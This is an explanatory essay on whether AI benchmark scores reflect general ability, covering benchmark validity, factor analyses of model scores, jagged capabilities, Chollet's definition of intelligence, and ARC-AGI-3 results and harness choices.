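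Much of this practice takes the form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that he thought developers took inspiration from benchmarks when choosing these tasks, probably without intending to. He thought they did so because they wanted a new model's scores to look good on release day. He was partly relying on what he had heard about other companies, and outsiders can't check his claim because the leading developers do not publish their training tasks.

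Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said current models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more to train them on.

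A competition result shows how good a student has become but not how much practice it took. Success after 100 hours of practice suggests a quick learner who will probably do well elsewhere, while success after 10,000 hours mainly shows the effect of the practice. A manager can assume that an employee's practice was limited, but anyone looking at a model's score has to assume that the model practiced extensively. The AI researcher François Chollet draws a related distinction between having a skill and being able to learn new ones.

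As evidence for the gap, Sutskever described an experience familiar to people who program with AI. A user asks a model to fix a bug, and the fix introduces a second bug. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first. Models have become much better at programming since then, so the example may be out of date, but his broader claim that models generalise far worse than people does not depend on it.

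Patel suggested wider practice as a possible remedy. If drilling on coding contests does not produce good judgement about software, developers could add exercises in building useful applications, and do the same for other skills. That could work for any job that someone can turn into graded exercises, and a developer with enough money could cover many jobs. It is less promising for surprises like the damp cardboard in Dana's stockroom.

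### Short tasks with clear answers

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are short, fully specified and easy to grade, because a computer can mark thousands of answers in minutes and there is little room to dispute the results. But this leaves out a lot of ordinary work. The manager's instruction about the blue boxes would make a poor benchmark question, because only someone who knew that stockroom could answer or mark it.

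For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers at leading AI conferences, nearly all published in the few years up to 2024. They recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, where its tasks came from and how it scored the answers.

| What the benchmark papers did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they set out to measure | 78.2% |
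| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Scored at least some answers by exact match with a key | 81.3% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used statistical tests or gave margins of error | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions were open to dispute, and Bean and colleagues found a weakness in nearly every paper. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately well. The review also left out benchmarks that companies had released without peer review, including some of the most quoted ones. Still, most of the papers had neither a margin of error nor a few dozen human volunteers, and adding them would not take much.

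About 12% of the benchmarks also sampled poorly, taking all their questions from whatever dataset was convenient. The AIME contest, for example, is a convenient source of hard problems, but students take it without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on AIME problems is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle the awkward numbers that are usual in a shop's accounts.

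Even a sound benchmark can mislead people if its name suggests it measures more than it does. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K, a popular collection of school math word problems. They judged it a generally valid test of school mathematics but were less comfortable treating it as a test of logical reasoning, a use its creators had also suggested.

Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) describes the same habit across the field. Mitchell borrows the phrase "wishful mnemonics" from Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers were giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND". He recommended a neutral label such as "G0034" until someone had shown that the code understood anything. Researchers later gave benchmarks names such as the "General Language Understanding Evaluation", or GLUE. When systems outscored people on tests like this, headlines announced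 that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Some of those systems had only learned statistical patterns in the questions that pointed to the right answer.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, a 2020 paper by Raji, Bender and colleagues, compares benchmarks for general ability to the museum in the Sesame Street children's book that inspired its title. The museum claims to contain everything in the whole wide world, with a room for carrots and another for things one finds on a wall. But when Grover opens a door marked "Everything Else", he finds himself outdoors. Raji and colleagues argue that making a benchmark larger still leaves out most of the world, and that designers choose what to include by convenience or personal taste. GLUE's creators, for instance, picked its tasks partly by asking colleagues informally.

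Raji and colleagues also give examples of what high scores could hide. On a well-known reading test, researchers shuffled the words of the questions until they made no sense, and systems with good scores still answered many correctly. Those systems were far weaker than today's, so the example shows only that a system can score well on a reading test without much reading. Raji and colleagues criticise Sutskever, among others, for reading too much into benchmarks. In 2018 he used results on ImageNet and GLUE to support the claim that AGI might be possible in the short term. By 2025 he was puzzled by how well models scored compared with how economically useful they were.

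A test can be informative without containing everything. Raji and colleagues conclude that a truly general benchmark is impossible, and they are right that no finite test can contain everything. But the manager can still learn a lot from Maya's twenty questions, which leave out most of bookkeeping, because she did not know which twenty he would ask. The tester has to draw the sample fairly from the whole range of tasks. The sample misleads if some kinds of task had no chance of being selected, which is almost always true of vague instructions and unexpected leaks.

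### The best of many attempts

Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Its score on a single run will usually fall between about 65 and 75. If the developer runs the test ten times and publishes the best result, the published score will be about 77 on average, even though the model has not changed.

Developers can make the same kind of choice between versions and settings. In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Meta had tuned that version for conversation and not released it. The version the public could download ranked 32nd. The choice of harness can matter even more, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

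A model's best result is fair evidence of whether it can ever do a task. Bean and colleagues mention a study in which the highest scores came from answers the model rarely gave, so it could do the tasks but was unlikely to succeed on any given attempt. That is useful to know if someone can check every attempt and keep the good one. But nobody checks ten versions of a delivery count, and a shop given nine wrong counts and one right one would not know which to believe.

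### The first-step fallacy

The argument that an impressive result may not lead to general ability is older than benchmarks. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who took up machine translation in 1951, gave the name "first-step fallacy" to the assumption that it will. He thought it was usually far easier to get a machine to do a task badly than to get it from there to doing the task well.

In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that he believed progress in his own field had stalled after ten years, and he called full automation "wholly utopian". By 1952 researchers had shown that little more than a mechanical dictionary could turn Russian scientific papers into rough English that an expert could usually follow with some effort. A famous public demonstration came two years later, and governments around the world began funding research. A human translator uses knowledge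 of physics to decide whether "slow" in "slow neutrons and protons" also describes the protons, and the programs had no such knowledge. They also could not handle misprints, which he thought "even a dull key-puncher" could quickly learn to correct.

Today's language models translate scientific papers well and have no trouble with misprints. Bar-Hillel was right that the early success did not mean the rest would soon follow, since good automatic translation took roughly another half century, but he was wrong that it would never come. It came from letting machines learn from enormous amounts of text, and in 1962 he had dismissed talk of learning machines as premature at best.

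The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned Bar-Hillel's point into a criticism of AI as a whole. As Mitchell recounts, he objected to the belief that AI researchers were "inching along a continuum" towards real intelligence, so that any improvement counted as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey does get higher, but climbing trees cannot take it to the moon. Mitchell lists systems that people greeted as a first step to general AI, including Deep Blue and the language model GPT-3. In her view, researchers keep running into the problem of common sense.

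The monkey comparison was easier to defend when each program did one thing than it is now that a language model can improve at law, programming and translation in a single year. In 2021, Mitchell listed self-driving cars and conversational companions among the things that had proved harder than expected. Five years later, driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots. The fallacy is a good reason not to infer general competence from one success, but it doesn't help us estimate how far away general competence is.

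### Problems that nobody had solved

Leakage cannot explain the Riemann proof, because no earlier proof existed. Nor can it explain the two Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra solved without human guidance. A computer checked those proofs, so a faulty answer key could not have affected the outcome. The three proofs show that the models can do more than repeat what they have seen, and they make it more plausible that much of the models' success on ordinary mathematics benchmarks did not come from leakage.

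Hard questions are also less likely to leak. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that easy questions circulate widely, while specialists write the hardest ones under controlled conditions and share them with few people. As a result, the most trustworthy evidence about AI comes from tests of very difficult, specialised work, which is far from anything Dana does in a day.

However, solving a new problem does not show that a model is like Sutskever's second student. Programming contests always set new problems, and the student with 10,000 hours of practice still wins them. Mathematics is also unusually easy for a machine to practise, because a program such as Lean can check millions of attempted proofs without a human teacher. A model could become a great mathematician this way and learn very little about anything that lacks an automatic checker.

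If Maya had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the manager could safely assume that she could read a label and count to eleven, because people who prove theorems have also spent years doing everyday tasks. A proof by a model is only weak evidence that it can do such tasks, so it has to be tested on them directly. But the weakness of that evidence doesn't show that the model can't do them. Similarly, if the manager found out that Maya had seen the bookkeeping questions in advance, he would need another way to assess her bookkeeping, but he couldn't conclude that she was bad at it.

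## Do gains on separate benchmarks reflect one general ability?

People who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, so one test can stand in for many. The psychologist Charles Spearman observed this pattern in 1904 and proposed that a single general ability, *g*, explains it. If AI models are similar, a rise in mathematics scores would be fair evidence that they have also improved at things no benchmark covers, perhaps even following vague instructions or fixing a leaking pipe. Several researchers have looked for a general ability in AI models by applying psychologists' methods to tables of benchmark scores.

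### How a table of scores becomes one number

Suppose that four models have taken three benchmarks, with these invented scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| C | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| D | 90 | 90 | 70 |

Models C and D beat A and B on every benchmark, but the order within each pair depends on the benchmark. Principal component analysis finds the one rating per model that best reproduces the whole table.

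1. **Measure the spread.** Each column averages 60. Subtracting 60 from every score, squaring the differences and adding them up gives 6,000. This total measures the variance in the table.
2. **Find the best rating.** A model's rating is a weighted sum of its three differences from 60. A computer finds the weights that recover as much of the table as possible, which here are 0.61 for mathematics and 0.56 each for coding and law. This weighted sum is the first component. Model A's rating is −40.7 and model D's is +40.7.
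3. **Rebuild the table from the ratings.** To predict a score, multiply the model's rating by the benchmark's weight and add 60. For model A this gives 35 in mathematics and 37 in both coding and law, while its real scores were 30, 50 and 30. The squared errors across the whole table add up to about 1,060, or 18% of 6,000.

The ratings account for the other 82%, so a researcher would report that the first component explains 82% of the variance. "Explains" means only that one number per model can reproduce that much of the table, not that anyone has found a cause. The second component does the same for the remaining errors. In this example it is the difference between coding and law, and it explains another 13%.

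Even a table of random numbers has a first component, and with three unrelated benchmarks that component would still explain at least a third of the variance. Researchers therefore keep only the components that are larger than those found in random tables of the same size. Some use factor analysis, a related method that considers only the variation that benchmarks share.

### What researchers found in real scores

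Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, examined 591 language models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Part of the difference may arise because the tests were long and gave very consistent results, whereas people get tired during long tests. The models were also small by today's standards.

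Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a 2025 analysis of stronger models on more varied tests, including operating a computer and interpreting video. The first component explained about half of the variance in scores. Models scored high on a much weaker second component if they did well as agents and badly at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called it "Claudiness".

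Two analyses from 2026 also found one dominant factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but only 19 had scores on all five benchmarks used in the main analysis. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and 10 benchmarks and concludes that many popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

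The most careful analysis, Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026), uses scores that one organisation produced with the same harness for every model. The data come from July 2026 and include four benchmarks that imitate paid work. Zhu hid each of these four in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The work benchmarks did not form a separate group. Models that do well on academic tests therefore usually do well on these simulated jobs too.

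| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

The share is largest for the smallest set of tests and smallest for the most varied set. This is what one would expect if a wider range of tests revealed more separate abilities, though the analyses also differ in other ways, such as how they handle missing scores. The tasks of ordinary life are more varied than any of these sets.

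### What a common factor leaves out

Suppose the invented table had a fourth benchmark, a test of stockroom work on which the four models score 5, 10, 15 and 20 and Dana, the stockroom worker, scores 95. With the columns rescaled to the same spread, the first component would explain 85% of the variance instead of 82%, because the stockroom scores rise in step with the mathematics scores. The evidence for a general ability would look stronger, although the best model would still score 75 points below Dana on stockroom work. The method subtracts each column's average at the start, so it can show that models improve together but not how good any of them is.

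If all four models scored zero on the stockroom test, their scores would not vary and the test would drop out of the analysis. Similarly, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, so a comparison of those two models would leave out the ability that Dana uses to remember a door code.

Most abilities that models lack don't appear in the data even as zero scores, because researchers use the benchmarks that developers already run, and developers mostly run benchmarks that their models can attempt. Zhu kept only benchmarks with scores for at least 60 models, and left the one benchmark that used images out of the main analysis because including it would have cut the sample by about a third. None of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests covered spatial ability, and they acknowledge that this may have inflated their general factor. For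 this reason, they wrote of "artificial general ability" instead of "artificial general intelligence".

The choice of tests also affects how many factors appear. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, analysed 60 models on 44 benchmarks and found several factors that correspond to recognisable skills. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes disagreements about the number of factors to test sets that are not diverse enough. Psychologists needed decades to assemble tests covering most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

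Release dates also make it harder to tell whether correlated scores reflect one general ability. A 2026 model beats a 2023 model on almost everything, and this alone produces high correlations, whatever the reason for the improvement. Similarly, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic all rise together among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, and one component would explain most of the variance, although bigger feet don't improve reading. Epoch AI warns that this problem affects its own correlations between benchmarks, which have a median of 0.73.

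When Krakauer subtracted the trend over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. The same step lowered Zhu's main measure, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 models, however, the true change could be anything from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. A sizeable common factor still seems to remain among models of the same age. Part of the trend is presumably real improvement in whatever general ability the models have, so subtracting it may remove too much.

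The common factor may be weakening. Krakauer found that it explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. But the second group had only four models, too few to establish a trend.

### Jagged abilities

A common factor across benchmarks is compatible with jaggedness, in which a model is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others that look easier. The common factor describes only how models differ from one another, and every model can be weak at the same tasks.

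The term comes from an experiment on management consultants that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues published as a working paper in September 2023. According to *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from the D3 Institute at Harvard, they randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some of the tasks involved developing and launching a new product, and included brainstorming, analysis and persuasive writing. On these tasks, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked roughly 25% faster and produced work that human graders rated about 32% higher.

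Dell'Acqua and colleagues also tested consultants on a brand strategy case in which the numbers in a spreadsheet supported one answer and remarks in the interview notes supported another. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who had also received the introduction to prompts. GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the clue in the interview notes, and many consultants accepted its polished answer.

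Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier" that separates the tasks AI does well from those it does badly. Tasks that people find about equally hard can fall on opposite sides, and professionals have no obvious way to tell which side a task is on. The evidence comes from one model, now more than three years old, and one task outside the frontier, a brand case that a current model might well solve. The experiment also measured consultants working with an AI assistant, not the assistant alone.

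*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) stresses that a model's weak spots can be very small and hard to see. A model may answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. This matters for ordinary work because employers can't easily tell which tasks to give to someone else. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out that the pattern is easy to observe but hard to explain, because researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task requires or whether a large model carries them out.

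In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) wrote 155 open-ended science questions, such as how to detect a new force of nature. They asked 19 models, some of them in several versions, for one idea after another until a model repeated itself or stopped making sense. A model's score was the number of acceptable ideas. These scores had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on a similar test of everyday creativity, so models that did well on one test usually did well on the other, but with clear exceptions. OpenAI's models did relatively better on everyday questions and Anthropic's on scientific ones.

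The stronger models were also more uneven across topics. They produced long lists of ideas for some questions and very few for others, while weak models produced short lists for everything. Part of this is expected, because a model that averages 30 ideas has more room to vary than one that averages three. But even the strongest models did poorly on some questions. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Mathur and colleagues did not give the questions to people, so the results don't show where an ordinary scientist would have done better.

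### One ability, or many separate purchases?

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for why scores rise together, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". On the deep account, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises scores on all of them. On the contingent account, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to improve all the abilities at once.

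The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng gives a version of the contingent account in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. He accepts that language models are far more general than earlier programs, because they learned from the public web, which covers almost every subject. But developers have now used nearly all of that text. To get a model to handle a particular programming language or a specialised area of finance, they may have to find or generate a lot of data on it, remove poor examples and duplicates, and rephrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated websites for it to practise on.

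Ng points out that a typical person has read and practised far less than a model, yet can handle a much wider range of tasks. Ng's examples of tasks that models found hard were writing in styles that many editors can manage and using simple websites reliably. Models have since become much better at operating computers, but this doesn't count against Ng's argument, because Ng expected rapid progress to continue through this kind of laborious work.

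Both accounts predict rising scores on every benchmark that developers care about, but they differ about skills that nobody has trained for. Suppose a developer gives a model a lot of extra practice in mathematics and coding, but none in drawing up staff rotas. The deep account predicts that the model's rotas will improve as much as its proofs, while the contingent account predicts that they will improve only after the developer adds rota exercises.

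Only the developers could run this experiment properly, because outsiders don't know what a model has been trained for. Epoch AI suggests that outsiders could instead write a new benchmark for something unusual and check whether scores on it follow the general component. It adds that the result would be hard to interpret, because nobody outside the companies knows what counts as unusual for a model. Benchmarks that the best models fail also tend to attract the most attention, so the published ones may not be a fair sample. Zhu's prediction test does not solve this, since developers may well have trained for the hidden benchmarks too.

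The evidence is mixed. GPT-4 did well on a wide range of exams without special training for them, and earlier models trained only to predict the next word overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. Both results favour the deep account. "Claudiness" is some evidence for the contingent account, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models of that period were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on practice environments for particular industries, which would be strange if general training taught the same skills. Epoch AI considers the evidence from Claudiness weak, and notes that practice in one industry might also help in others.

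Gains on separate benchmarks probably reflect one general ability only in part, with skills transferring quite well between similar tasks and poorly between dissimilar ones. A history exam has much in common with a law exam, but little with repairing a dripping pipe.

### The village idiot and Einstein

If there is one general ability, we can ask how far apart people are on its scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that they are very close together. His diagram puts the "village idiot" and Einstein almost side by side, with other animals far below and much more room above. Their brains have nearly the same design, even though the difference between them looks enormous to people. If he is right, AI would spend a long time below the human range and then cross it quickly, so a system that reached Dana's level would overtake the best scientists soon afterwards.

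AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* presents evidence that the human range is wide. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to surpassing the world champion (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). The same progress took more than 30 years in Go (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020) and around 40 in draughts. People with similar brains can still perform very differently, just as runners' bodies have nearly the same design, yet the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

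Other skills fit Yudkowsky's picture better. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that programs took only three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. Even in Go, the last stretch took only about six months, according to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). In that time, programs went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating one of the world's best players. Progress in mathematics has been faster still. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 4 out of 10 on a mathematics scale that stops at calculus, and by November 2026 a model had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. AI Impacts warned that most of its examples were board games, and that the width of the human range shows little about how fast AI will improve.

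Informed people still dispute whether any system can do an ordinary job. If Yudkowsky's picture applied to general ability, a system that can do mathematics at this level would have passed the village idiot some time ago, and Dana shortly after, which would settle the question. The dispute suggests that skill in mathematics is a poor guide to a system's position on the line, or that there is no such line.

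Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, take the second view. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Reducing this ability to one number requires weighting the tasks, and equally reasonable weightings can give very different results. They think AI is likely to be a "strange" intelligence, superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, with occasional errors that few people would make. They add that such errors alone do not show that a system lacks general intelligence.

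That is fair as a point about intelligence, but a system that has to cope without constant help needs to be adequate at every task, and a high average doesn't make up for failing at one. GPT-4 already combined wide general knowledge with an inability to store long-term memories, a profile that no dull but functional human has. Its successors have improved on most things without becoming any more like Dana. If this continues, the last of Dana's everyday tasks that a system learns to do might be something like noticing a leak, when the system is already a better mathematician, lawyer and programmer than almost anyone alive. It would go from being unable to replace her to being far more capable than her within about a year, without ever having resembled a person of modest all-round ability.

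## Can AI learn an unfamiliar task as quickly as an ordinary person?

Workers learn much of an ordinary job while doing it. Dana, for example, learned to use the new label printer in a few minutes. An AI system that learned that quickly could start a job with gaps in its abilities and fill them within days. The gaps would matter much more if its developer had to build practice material for every new printer.

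### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skill, and that skill is only the result. A developer can make a program skilled at almost any known task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data.

Chollet's definition covers a stated range of tasks and depends on how much the system had to go on. Its priors are what it already knew that bears on a task, and its experience is what it learns from practising the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the practice falls short of preparing it for the real thing. To define this, Chollet treats every solution as a computer program. He takes the shortest program that does perfectly in practice and the shortest one that does well enough on the test, and asks how much of the second a programmer would still have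 to write after being given the first:

difficulty = *H*(test solution | practice solution) / *H*(test solution)

Here *H* is the length of the shortest program that produces something, and the upright bar means "given". If the practice solution already passes the test, the difficulty is about 0. If it is no help at all, the difficulty is 1. In outline, a system's score on one task is then

difficulty / (priors + experience)

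and its intelligence is the average of these scores over the whole range, with more weight for the tasks that people value more. Suppose two systems master a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. If one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990, they score 0.025 and 0.0005. They have the same skill, but on this task the first is 50 times as intelligent.

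Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real system, partly because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. Chollet instead designed a test meant to be roughly fair to people and machines because it relies only on knowledge that people seem to be born with, such as the expectation that objects persist and that some things move with a purpose. The test, now called ARC-AGI-1, uses puzzles made of coloured squares. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025.

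AI now scores higher than ordinary people on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average worker recruited online solved 77% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and that the average person tested on ARC-AGI-2 scored 60%. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, though not on the same sets of puzzles as the people.

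Practice probably accounts for some of this lead. Models receive the puzzles as grids of digits, each standing for a colour. When testers gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think such a grid without mentioning ARC or colours, it correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC puzzles must therefore have been common in its training data.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to be harder to practise for. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026. The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, and the instructions to an AI model begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The designers kept words, numbers and conventions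 such as green for "go" out of the games. Each game has several levels. A player may pass the first by luck, but later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

Playing such a game is a little like learning to use the label printer without a colleague to demonstrate. The player has to try things, notice what happens, guess at the goal and change plan when the guess is wrong.

ARC Prize scores efficiency as well as success. For each level that an AI system completes, the score is

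(human actions / AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%, on that level. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. Squaring the ratio penalizes systems that try everything until something works. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last is worth five times as much as the first. Thinking does not count as an action, so a model can reason at length before each move.

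ARC Prize has changed its definition of "human actions." According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the standard at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, and no level could score above 100%. In April the foundation switched to roughly the median of the testers who finished the level, because one player's lucky early choice could set an unreasonably low number of actions. It also raised the cap on each level to 115%, so that a very good level can offset a slightly poor one, but a whole game still cannot score above 100%.

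### What an ordinary person scores

The ARC Prize Foundation often states that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, meaning that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. The testers were members of the public in San Francisco, who received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they completed. The foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which only 145 (42%) were completed. All ten people who tried one of the games finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

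People can also finish a level without getting a full score. Someone who takes 14 moves on a level where the median finisher took 10 gets 51%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the recorded games that the average tester scored 48%. The recorded attempts rule out Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score above 90%. The average is probably lower on the private games, which ARC Prize uses for its official scores, because those games are harder.

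An ordinary person's mark is therefore somewhere below 50%, and a system at 100% is matching the typical person among those who succeeded.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1% in May. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July. According to Alberto, it usually worked out how a game behaved but failed to turn that understanding into a plan of many steps. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored about four times as much.

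ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the September model, one for each of two harnesses, and later models have also had two. The November figures for the standard harness come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
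| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the game levels. In its notes, it wrote each game's mechanics as logical rules, using a shorthand it had invented to track the state of play.

Smaller models are far behind. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, well above the average person, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Being good at static puzzles evidently does not make a model good at games it has to explore.

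The foundation announced the results of its yearly contest, ARC Prize 2026, on 4 December. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The Austrian runner-up finished 1.4 points behind in a field of 4,923 teams, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Nobody has won the $700,000 that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers to the first eligible entry to score 100%. Contestants build their systems specially for these games, so their scores are weaker evidence of a general ability to learn than the commercial models' scores are.

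### Which score counts?

The two harnesses differ in what the model retains from one move to the next. With the standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from earlier moves, in a form that only the model's developer can read. When the record grows too long, the adapter has the model compress it into a summary, a step called compaction.

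OpenAI had argued for this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the grid takes up at least 4,096 characters, so the record could hold only about 42 of them, and in a long game the model could no longer see the start. When OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction, two settings its own products use, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

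ARC Prize had good reasons to use a plain harness, because a clever one can build in much of its designer's understanding, and the benchmark is supposed to measure the model's. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness with a few public games in mind. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%. On a game the researchers had not seen, the model scored 0% with or without the harness, though that game is hard and only two of 14 human testers finished it.

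Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's argument. In a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that comparisons between companies become less even when each uses its own settings, but thought this was acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

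The provider adapter gives the fairer number for a comparison with Dana, because the human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and it incidentally shows how well a model works from its own notes.

Neither number shows how much a model had practised on similar games. The private games are designed to differ from the public ones, but a developer could generate thousands of similar games for a model to train on. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the two earlier benchmarks. In Chollet's terms, the test limits a model's experience of each particular game but not of games like it. Most of the human testers had presumably played video games too, but not thousands designed to resemble this test.

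GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. A human tester cost about $17 a game, based on an average of nine games per session. The model therefore learned in as few moves as the typical successful person, but at roughly 20 times the cost.

When OpenAI's o3 did well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet wrote that passing the benchmark did not amount to achieving AGI. Some people still took the September score as a sign that AGI had arrived. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and treats each benchmark as a measure of the gap that remains at the time. It also cautions against reading the scores that outside teams report with their own harnesses as progress towards AGI.

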